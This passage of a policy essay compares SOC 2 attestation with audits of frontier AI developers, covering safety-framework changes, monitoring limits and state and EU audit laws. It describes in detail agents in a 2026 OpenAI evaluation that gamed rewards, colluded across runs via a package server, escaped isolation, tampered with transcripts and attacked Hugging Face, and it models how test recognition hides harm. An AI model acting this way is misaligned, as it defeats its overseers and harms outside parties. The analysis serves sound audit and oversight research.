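The main advantage of internal auditors is access. They already work within the developer's security arrangements, so they can read logs and test results that the developer would hesitate to show an outsider. They can also respond faster. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which might be quick enough to affect the next release. The work is still substantial. Their sample plan allocates 280 days to three subjects: tests for dangerous cyber capabilities, the filters that block harmful answers, and incident response.

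Outsiders have less reason to trust the result, because the developer employs the auditors and may keep their findings private. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. An auditor in that position should offer only limited assurance and explain what she couldn't see.

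Internal audit and attestation would work well together. Larkfield's internal auditors could check every release as it happened and give their working papers to the outside auditor, who would repeat some of the tests. The board would then hear about the late signature within weeks, and the public would eventually have an independent reason to believe the rest of the record.

### The developer can rewrite the standard

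The main objection to such an attestation is that the developer writes the framework and can change it. A developer that can replace any commitment it fails to meet will probably pass.

Anthropic's policy shows how far a framework can change. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

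The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment if necessary in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

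Anthropic makes a serious argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also says this situation had not yet arisen. Even if the argument is right, a promise that depends on what competitors do is much weaker than one that doesn't, and people who had relied on the earlier version had no say in the change.

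The usual reply is that an attestation would at least record the change and any breach before it. Suppose Larkfield decides that 70 people need access to its weights, although the limit is 40. If it raises the limit to 80 on June 1 and makes the extra 30 people eligible the next day, the auditor has no breach to report. If it makes them eligible on May 20, she has a 12-day breach to report, even though the limit was later raised. She would apply each version of the framework to the days when it was in force, list the changes, and check that the right people approved them.

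This reply is right about breaches, and Anthropic's late tests in 2024 are a good example. Anthropic disclosed the delay in the same update in which it extended the testing interval from three months to six. Under the new rule, tests done after three months and three days would have been on time. The disclosure was voluntary, and another company might not have made it, but an auditor would have reported the lapse either way.

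The reply is weaker on the changes themselves, because readers may be able to find them without an auditor. Anthropic publishes old versions of its safety framework and a log of what changed. An auditor could also confirm that the board approved each change and that the company published it on time, but Anthropic's rules can allow publication as late as the day the change takes effect.

Frequent changes to the framework would also make the report hard to interpret. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. An auditor examining the 12 months to June 30 would have had to apply version 2.2 and four later ones. Some of the revisions strengthened the policy. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews, and the July revision required Anthropic to disclose when it leaves something out of a public risk report. The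 July revision also reduced the number of employees who must receive the full report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. An auditor could have found full compliance both before and after that change.

Even before Anthropic dropped the most important sentence in its old policy, an auditor would have struggled to attest to it. She could have checked whether the company had put particular safeguards in place, but not whether they kept risks "below acceptable levels", for the same reason that she couldn't sign Larkfield's fifth sentence. The new promises about competitors are no easier to attest to, because she could confirm that management had considered what competitors were doing but could hardly confirm that it had interpreted the evidence correctly.

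Audits could even make frameworks worse, because a developer that expects an auditor to report every missed deadline has a reason to stop setting deadlines. Anthropic concluded from its first year that its policy needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of compliance. It had a legitimate reason to want flexibility, since the three-month testing interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. But auditors often can't examine flexible commitments, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer loosened a rule to improve its tests or to avoid an embarrassing report.

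SOC 2 has a weaker form of the same problem, because the insurer can hold the AI company to its contract or leave. The public has no contract that holds a developer to its safety framework. Legislators have begun to fill this gap. California, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

If Larkfield had to announce a weaker commitment 60 days before it took effect, employees, journalists and officials could object while the old rule still applied. The auditor could also report the year's results against both the old wording and the new. Readers would then see whether Larkfield had changed a rule it was already struggling to follow.

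Outside criteria would help more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and that they set criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's approach. This is already partly feasible for security. Anthropic describes some of its recommendations for protecting model weights by reference to a security level defined by the research organization RAND. A developer can't lower that level by editing its own policy. It could still delete the reference, but readers would know which standard it had dropped.

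## What evidence about controls cannot show about a model

In an attestation, the auditor gathers evidence about what people and software did, such as who approved a release or how quickly someone answered an alert. A model's safety depends only partly on these actions. A developer could meet every criterion, including those it didn't write and can't change, and still release a harmful model.

### Whether a control ran and whether it helped

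Suppose Larkfield's models complete 100,000 runs in a month and do something harmful in 100 of them, such as attacking a computer unrelated to the task. A monitoring program reads every run and raises 1,000 alerts. Ninety of the alerts are for harmful runs, and the other 910 are false alarms. Larkfield requires its staff to review every alert within an hour.

The auditor samples 25 alerts, finds that staff reviewed each one promptly, and notes no exceptions. Her result is correct, because staff reviewed all 1,000 alerts. But ten harmful runs never raised an alert, so nobody looked at them.

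Evidence that a control operated does not show that it reduced the risk. To show that, an assessor also needs to know how many harmful runs the monitor catches and what the staff do about them. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful runs, and the staff wrongly close 40 of those alerts as false alarms. The control has operated every time but has stopped only half of the harmful runs.

"The outcome was safe" is another separate claim. Larkfield could get through a month without damage even with a useless monitor, if its model happened to attempt nothing harmful. Or the monitor could catch 90 of 100 harmful runs, and one of the ten it missed could still cause a disaster.

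When an auditor writes in a Type II report that controls "operated effectively", she is only partly saying that they reduced the risk. She also judges whether their design is suitable, and she could object to a monitor that misses one harmful run in ten. But she normally judges the design by reasoning about the control, not by measuring how much it misses. She can't calculate the miss rate from the file of alerts, since it contains only the runs the monitor flagged.

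She could look for missed cases among the 99,000 runs without an alert. But only ten of those runs were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time. It would be more efficient for specialists to stage harmful runs and count how many the monitor flags. If it flagged 90 of 100, its true detection rate for runs of that kind would probably be between 82 and 95 percent. The test would still provide little evidence about kinds of attack that the specialists hadn't thought of.

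### Do SOC 2 reports predict fewer breaches?

Evidence that a security control worked does not show that a company's data is safe. A company may close every former employee's account on time and still lose its customers' data to an attacker who exploits a software flaw. There is little published evidence on whether companies with clean SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches, and the closest studies concern other kinds of audits.

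For *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld collected SOC reports by hand and found that about 29 percent of S&P 500 companies had them. Companies that manage data for corporate customers were more likely to get one. The audits were associated with a 70 percent increase in audit-related fees, or about $900,000 a year. Schoenfeld treats the fees as a lower bound on what the audits are worth, assuming that managers buy them only when the benefits exceed the costs. But managers may buy the audits to make sales easier rather than to improve security, so the fees don't show that the audits prevent breaches.

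*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) provides better evidence. Liu studied audits of public companies' accounts, in which auditors also test the computer systems that produce the figures. Careful companies may choose better auditors and also have fewer breaches for other reasons, so she looked for improvements in auditing that the companies hadn't chosen. The PCAOB began inspecting different audit firms at different times, and earlier research had found that its inspections improve audits. Liu found that clients of inspected firms were less likely to have a data breach than clients of firms not yet inspected. She also found that after one client had a breach, the auditor's other clients had fewer breaches, presumably because the auditor had learned from it.

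Liu's results suggest that good auditing can improve security even when security isn't its main purpose. Auditors may notice weaknesses that affect other systems, and managers may take more care when they expect someone to check. But she compared better audits with worse ones, so her results aren't evidence that merely having a report makes a company safer.

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examined American hospitals that attested to meeting the first stage of a federal standard for electronic health records. These hospitals had fewer external breaches in the short term but did not continue to improve the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later, and attestation had no apparent link with malicious breaches by insiders. The early rise may mean that the hospitals had become better at noticing accidents, a general problem with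 measuring security by reported breaches. The attestations were also the hospitals' own statements, unlike the accountants' opinions in SOC 2 reports.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in those with mature security operations. Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) reports that Corey Angst of Notre Dame and his colleagues expected hospitals that used more security systems to have fewer breaches, but found that they did not.

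Individual cases don't settle the question. LiteLLM and METR both had security incidents in 2026 after receiving SOC 2 reports, but neither is a good example of a breach at a company with a sound, clean Type II report. LiteLLM had used Delve, whose customers' reports are in dispute, and METR's report was only a Type I.

Even a long list of better examples would prove little without a comparison group. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies with clean reports have a breach in a year, compared with 40 of 1,000 otherwise similar companies without reports. A journalist could name 30 companies that had breaches despite clean reports, even though the companies with reports were breached a quarter less often. The difference could also easily be due to chance. A researcher would need roughly 5,300 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Such a study is impossible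 for frontier developers because there are only a handful of them.

### Why the gap is wider for frontier models

An engineer who writes a payroll program specifies what it should do, and an auditor can check the program against that specification. Developers instead shape much of a model's behavior by rewarding successful results in training, and the model may learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended.

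OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a model that was asked during training to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model found a weakness in the setup, copied the original, and received the reward, which made similar behavior more likely. In another case, a model had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no way to do this. The model took control of the machine and changed the time anyway. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. An auditor could have found every approval for that training run in order even though the probing was increasing.

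A further problem is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Let *h* be the share of real situations in which a model does something harmful, and *q* the share of tests that it recognizes. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise acts as it would in real use, the testers will observe:

harmful behavior in tests = *h* × (1 − *q*)

If *h* is 1 percent and *q* is 80 percent, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, one fifth of the true rate. If the model recognizes every test, they will see no harmful behavior. An auditor who samples change tickets can reduce her uncertainty by drawing more of them, but more tests wouldn't correct this error, because the tests differ from real use in a way the model can detect.

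According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the models involved in the Hugging Face attack knew that a program would score their work. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20 percent of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. This shows that models can work out what an examiner is likely to look at and try to change it, which is different from behaving well only during tests.

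Some agents succeeded in tampering with records on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it ran one command when it had run another. These were minor trials, and the agents' preparations were still visible in the transcripts. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs. An auditor would have to find out which before relying on such transcripts, because inspecting records is better than asking questions only if the subject of the examination can't change the records.

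A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software around it. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't attribute this drop to the model recognizing a test. A result from one setup may therefore be poor evidence of how the model behaves in another.

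New abilities can also make a risk assessment obsolete. OpenAI says its network controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents then found previously unknown flaws and worked together without permission. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did. An assessment that tested one agent at a time would have missed what they could do together.

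Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer that updates its risk assessment once a year would therefore release about three models under each assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse when an assumption no longer holds.

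Finally, as with Larkfield's commitment on residual risk, there is no accepted measure of how safe is safe enough. Gomez and colleagues described standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still nascent in December 2025, and the 2026 findings illustrate the gap. OpenAI says that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the attack. No standard specifies what share of dangerous actions such a reviewer has to catch, or whether "most" is enough.

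### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents in separate environments without direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a shared internal server.

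The tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other on the package server. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

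OpenAI's report includes a detailed timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a request for other agents on the package server |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
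| July 4 to 6 | The server fails. Staff discover that agents had taken it over, rebuild it and block the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its account of its controls has had little independent confirmation, because Wijk and colleagues were not asked to assess the safeguards and didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

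The alert of June 27 closely resembles the Larkfield example. The tool detected the activity, and the staff investigated promptly and correctly identified its source, but they made the wrong decision. If the rule had been to review every alert, an auditor would still have recorded no exception, because the staff had reviewed this one.

### What an auditor might have caught

The following table is a hindsight analysis. It assumes an auditor examined OpenAI's research environment in spring 2026, before the attack.

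| Failure | What she could have examined | Could she have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that were supposed to be separate shared one password-like credential | The design of access to the server | Probably |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning focused on coding work inside the company and not on research runs | The list of activities that the monitoring covered | Probably |
| Staff let the test continue after the June alert | The written rules on when to stop a test and who decides | Possibly, if the rules were unclear. She couldn't have predicted the decision |
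| Leaders responsible for incidents didn't learn of the agents' message board or grasp its importance | The rules on what staff must report, and to whom | Possibly |
| The agents worked together across separate runs | The risk assessment | Unlikely before May. After that, she could have asked whether staff had updated it |
| The server software had flaws that nobody knew about | Records of known flaws and repairs | No |
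| Training had rewarded cheating and probing | Approvals and plans for the training run | No, since someone had to study the model's behavior |

The warning signs look much clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI had deliberately chosen the shared credential so that agents could download packages. An auditor who asked about it in April would have heard a reasonable explanation, and the credential would have been one of a great many design choices she had to consider.

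The auditor also might never have looked at the research environment. OpenAI's SOC 2 report for the year to June 30, 2026, covers its business products, and OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data. An unqualified opinion could be entirely correct even if agents had taken over an internal research server four days before the period ended.

It is also doubtful that fixing the most obvious weakness would have prevented the attack. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Less than two days after the rebuilt server went online, agents used it to reach the internet again. They then broke into Hugging Face with the help of another flaw that nobody had known about. If an auditor had persuaded OpenAI to remove the credential in April, other routes would still have been open.

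Better monitoring and clearer rules for stopping a test would probably have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company made that estimate itself, after it had learned what to look for. The June alert also shows that staff can receive a warning and let the test continue.

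OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a much better control than a duty to review alerts, because it specifies what happens when staff are unsure. An auditor could check each severe alert against the 30-minute limit, but would still need separate tests to learn how many dangerous runs raise no alert.

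### Other audits also stop short of outcomes

It may seem unfair to criticize attestation for not proving that a model is safe. Investors find an auditor's clean opinion on a company's accounts useful, though it doesn't guarantee that the company will make money next year. Customers also find a clean SOC 2 report useful, though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will steal the insurer's letters. Liu's study suggests that better audits can reduce breaches.

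Attestation can still be useful for AI developers. If an auditor had made OpenAI write down who could stop a test and when, that might have helped, even though it couldn't have guaranteed a safe result. Developers should fix wrong approvals and missing logs whether or not anyone can measure the remaining risk.

But the comparison with financial audits has two weaknesses. First, businesses have had a long time to learn which ordinary controls work. If a payroll control fails, employees complain on payday and the company can see what went wrong. The worst harms from frontier models may be so rare that a developer gets no such feedback until it is too late. Second, an auditor can compare a bank's controls with what has worked at thousands of other banks, but nobody has comparable experience with groups of AI agents that try to leave their environment.

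Besides relying on controls, financial auditors test some of the figures directly, for example by asking a bank to confirm the balance of a company's account. Liu notes that auditors have to do more of this direct testing if the controls over a system turn out to be weak. A SOC 2 auditor of an AI company has no equivalent evidence about the model's behavior, and someone has to test the model to get it.

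### What evaluations and safety cases add

Signed approvals cannot show what a model can do or tends to do. Testers find this out in a model evaluation by giving the model tasks and observing what it does. They can learn whether a novice gets useful help with a dangerous experiment, or how often an agent leaves its assigned environment.

According to Gomez and colleagues, examining the model itself gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but that evidence costs the most to gather and goes out of date fastest. A filter that blocks harmful requests in March may fail in May because users have found a new way around it.

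Evaluations can also mislead if the tasks are flawed. OpenAI wanted ExploitGym to measure whether its models could exploit particular software flaws. About 22 percent of the tasks had never been solved, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these. On many of them, the test in effect measured how a persistent model behaves when it can't succeed honestly, which turned out to be important but wasn't what OpenAI intended to measure.

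Studying a model's behavior in detail takes a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyze roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and they substantially revised their report as OpenAI gave them more complete data. They took no payment, but they couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published.

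Even excellent evaluations don't establish that a developer is safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from models, computing hardware and management decisions together, so testing any one of them in isolation isn't enough. A developer has to explain how the different pieces of evidence support its conclusion, and a safety case is a way to do this. Suppose Larkfield wants to show that it can safely run 10,000 cybersecurity tests. Its safety case might make four claims:

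1. At most one run in 1,000 will get out of its environment.
2. The monitor will detect at least 90 percent of the runs that get out.
3. Staff will stop every detected run within 30 minutes.
4. A run can't do serious damage in 30 minutes.

If the claims are true, about ten runs will get out, and staff will stop nine of them in time. Larkfield then has to argue that the remaining run is an acceptable risk, or add another safeguard. A reader who disagrees can point to the claim she doubts. She couldn't do this with a list of controls, because the list doesn't state how much each control is supposed to achieve.

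| Claim | Who could best test it |
|---|---|
| Few runs get out | Security specialists who attack the environment, and an auditor who checks its settings |
| The monitor detects 90 percent | Evaluators who stage harmful runs |
| Staff respond in 30 minutes | An auditor who compares alerts with the times at which runs stopped |
| Little damage is possible in 30 minutes | Specialists who know what the model can do |

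Larkfield's argument also depends on an easily missed assumption that each run escapes detection independently. The monitor misses only one run in ten on average, but the misses may happen together. If one agent finds a way to avoid the monitor and tells the others, all ten may go undetected. OpenAI's agents shared techniques this way, so a safety case that treated each run as independent would have badly underestimated the risk. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield had written and approved its safety case without noticing this mistake. Larkfield also needs reviewers who understand the models well enough to challenge the argument.

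### What attestation adds to them

An evaluation report is only useful if it describes what happened, and auditors are good at checking this. Larkfield's auditor can already confirm from the files' fingerprints that the company tested the model it released, and she could check several other facts in a similar way.

An evaluator who sees only a developer's published test result can't tell whether the developer reported every attempt. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test on any given attempt. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the model has about a 67 percent chance of appearing to pass. An auditor with the complete log of test runs can report that the model failed four of five attempts.

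The auditor can also compare the limits used in a test with those that customers get. In OpenAI's tests, agents could become more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task, so a ten-minute test may be a poor guide to what a model does in ten hours. If Larkfield's evidence of good behavior depends on a particular set of instructions, as OpenAI's hundredfold improvement does, she could check that every product includes them.

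Attestation could also make promised repairs more credible. After the attack, OpenAI announced stronger isolation, wider monitoring and changes to its training. An auditor could confirm that the new network barriers exist and that the monitoring covers what it is supposed to, but couldn't say whether the training changes removed the tendency to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes of such misbehavior. To answer this, they would have to study how the model learned the behavior and test it again afterwards.

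Someone also has to decide which models the tests should cover. Larkfield promises to test a model before anyone outside the company can use it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. If Larkfield had built the same prototype, its promise would not have required it to test the model, and the auditor could have truthfully reported full compliance while the agents were attacking another company.

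## Audit duties and proposals for frontier developers compared with SOC 2

A new Illinois law could give auditors a reason to examine models like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. From 2028, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers.

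The European Union has a code of practice under which developers have outside evaluators test their models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed more demanding audits, with four levels of assurance. They recommend the second level, AAL-2, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The table compares a Type II report with the Illinois audit, the EU code and AAL-2.

| | SOC 2 Type II | Illinois audit | EU code | Proposed AAL-2 audit |
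|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Trust services criteria and the company's commitments | The law and the developer's own framework | The code and the developer's own framework | The developer's claims and policies, regulations and best practice |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Not stated | Not stated | "Moderate" |
| Period | Usually six to 12 months | An audit every year, period not stated | Tests of each model | Months of work, with some continuous monitoring |
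| Boundary | The service the company selects | Frontier models, including internal use | The model | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly |
| Auditor | A licensed accounting firm | Anyone competent, with experience of hiring frontier safety experts | Qualified independent evaluators | Accredited evaluation organizations |
| Who pays | The company | The developer, but not according to the result | Not stated | Preferably not the developer alone |
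| Who reads the result | Customers and other permitted readers | The public and state officials, with redactions | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The board in full, the public in summary |
| After a bad finding | Customers may complain or leave | The state can seek a penalty if the developer broke the law | The developer must deal with the risk, and the EU can enforce its AI Act | Recommendations, and whatever a law or contract adds |

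California and New York aren't in the table because neither requires frontier developers to have an audit.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.

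A developer must cover all ten subjects, but it decides how strict to be about each. Larkfield could let 40 people use its weights, while a competitor could let 4,000. As in SOC 2, the auditor would measure each company largely against its own promises. Developers may also change those promises, and have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might learn about a weaker limit a month after Larkfield started using it.

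Larkfield's fifth commitment, "Residual risk is acceptable," would be hard to audit. In a voluntary examination, the auditor could exclude it from her opinion. This is harder in Illinois, because the Act requires developers to comply with their frameworks and requires the auditor to report whether they substantially did. She would probably have to report that specialists had followed the procedure and explain why she reached no conclusion about the risk itself. Larkfield might prefer to delete the sentence, which adds little, before the first audit.

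Under the Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants normally use the first phrase for the standards on financial statement audits, which don't explain how to test an AI model. The Illinois General Assembly also didn't specify whether auditors must provide the reasonable assurance of an examination or the limited assurance of a review. One auditor might repeat some of Larkfield's model tests and another might only read policies and interview managers, yet both could report substantial compliance. Readers should be able to tell these audits apart, because each report must describe the audit method and the information the auditor reviewed.

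The period an audit must cover is also unsettled. Since the duty to follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028, no auditor can examine a full year of legally required compliance until 2029. An earlier report would have to cover a shorter period or, like a Type I report, a single date.

Illinois improves on SOC 2 most in how it sets the audit's boundary. The framework has to cover a model that gets around its developer's oversight during internal use, so Larkfield couldn't limit the audit to its customer-facing service. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including who is responsible for contractors' compliance, which might include the developer's supervision of a testing firm like Irregular. But the audit covers only one section of the Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the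 developer met that deadline.

An Illinois auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, but doesn't need an accountant's license. An evaluation firm could qualify, as could an accounting firm that hires specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules don't stop an auditor from getting most of her income from one developer or from taking a job there a month after she signs the audit report. It is unclear whether free computing credits, which METR used in its investigation at OpenAI, would count as a financial interest.

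The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a big change from SOC 2 for people who aren't the developer's customers. The developer writes the summary itself, although a materially false statement about its compliance would normally break the law. It may redact trade secrets and anything that threatens cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which suggests they may sometimes see one, but it doesn't give them a clear right to one.

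If a SOC 2 auditor found that Larkfield's chief safety officer had signed the second release five hours late, customers could complain. If the audit were the one required in Illinois, the attorney general could sue Larkfield for failing to follow its own framework and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and far less for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and a bad finding doesn't delay a release, though it would under some of the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

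Federal law might eventually replace these audits. Illinois can let developers comply instead with a federal law that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", and that Congress and other states might act.

### Auditors without an audit duty

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following those of California and New York but adding, among other things, a mandatory audit. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but a developer that rarely uses them can presumably say so.

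New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act also relies on published frameworks and reports to the state. A SOC 2 report gives a customer an outsider's conclusion about whether the company did what it said, which neither law guarantees the public.

In 2026 California passed two laws about the outsiders themselves. The first, as summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before offering or conducting the audits it covers. They must give the state specified information, pay a fee and include in each report a signed statement that they followed the law's rules. The public can report misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove auditors from the registry and refer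 cases to the attorney general.

Evaluators would risk losing their registration as well as their clients, just as accountants risk losing their licenses. (Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and the agency refers their violations to the California Board of Accountancy.) But legislators weakened the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. It also has a general rule against relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

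One argument for relaxing the draft was that a strict ban would exclude many of the few people who know how to test frontier models. Still, an auditor could now sign a favorable report and apply for a job at the developer days later. The general rule might apply if she had planned this during the audit, but someone would have to prove that she had.

The second law gives the same agency until January 1, 2028, to take steps toward selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill included a legal protection for developers that the final law lacks. If someone had sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

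A news article on the California State Senate's website describes the two laws as infrastructure for "a voluntary third-party review system". SOC 2 is voluntary too, but companies pay for it because customers won't buy from them without it. Developers have no comparable reason to volunteer for a review of catastrophic risks unless insurers, investors or large customers begin to ask for one. Virginia approved its own law on verification organizations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

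Illinois requires audits but has no registry of auditors, while California will have a registry that frontier developers are not required to use. The two could work well together if Illinois developers, or the state, treated registration in California as a minimum qualification for auditors.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with tests of models rather than audits of compliance. Developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if they can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified.

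The second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but a developer with demanding security rules might find that none qualify. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The developer sends its risk assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines.

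An evaluator under the code can check for things no SOC 2 auditor looks for, such as whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but doesn't sign an opinion on whether the developer followed its framework for the whole year. The code and the Illinois audit therefore cover different parts of the problem, and a developer that operates in both places could use each to check the other. For example, the Illinois auditor could confirm that the European evaluators received the same model the company released.

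The code is also broader than the California and New York laws. Brundage and colleagues judge that it fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behavior of AI systems, both of which the state laws cover only partially. It also partially covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the state laws leave out.

### The promises of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable.

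An external auditor could do anything from a few interviews to months of testing. The accord's value will depend on details such as the audit's criteria, period and level of assurance, which a SOC 2 engagement settles before the work begins. If a signatory breaks its promise, the public has less recourse than the insurer has when a supplier fails to produce the SOC 2 report its contract requires.

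Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators would presumably work inside the company for long periods and could see decisions as the company made them, whereas a SOC 2 auditor usually sees them months later.

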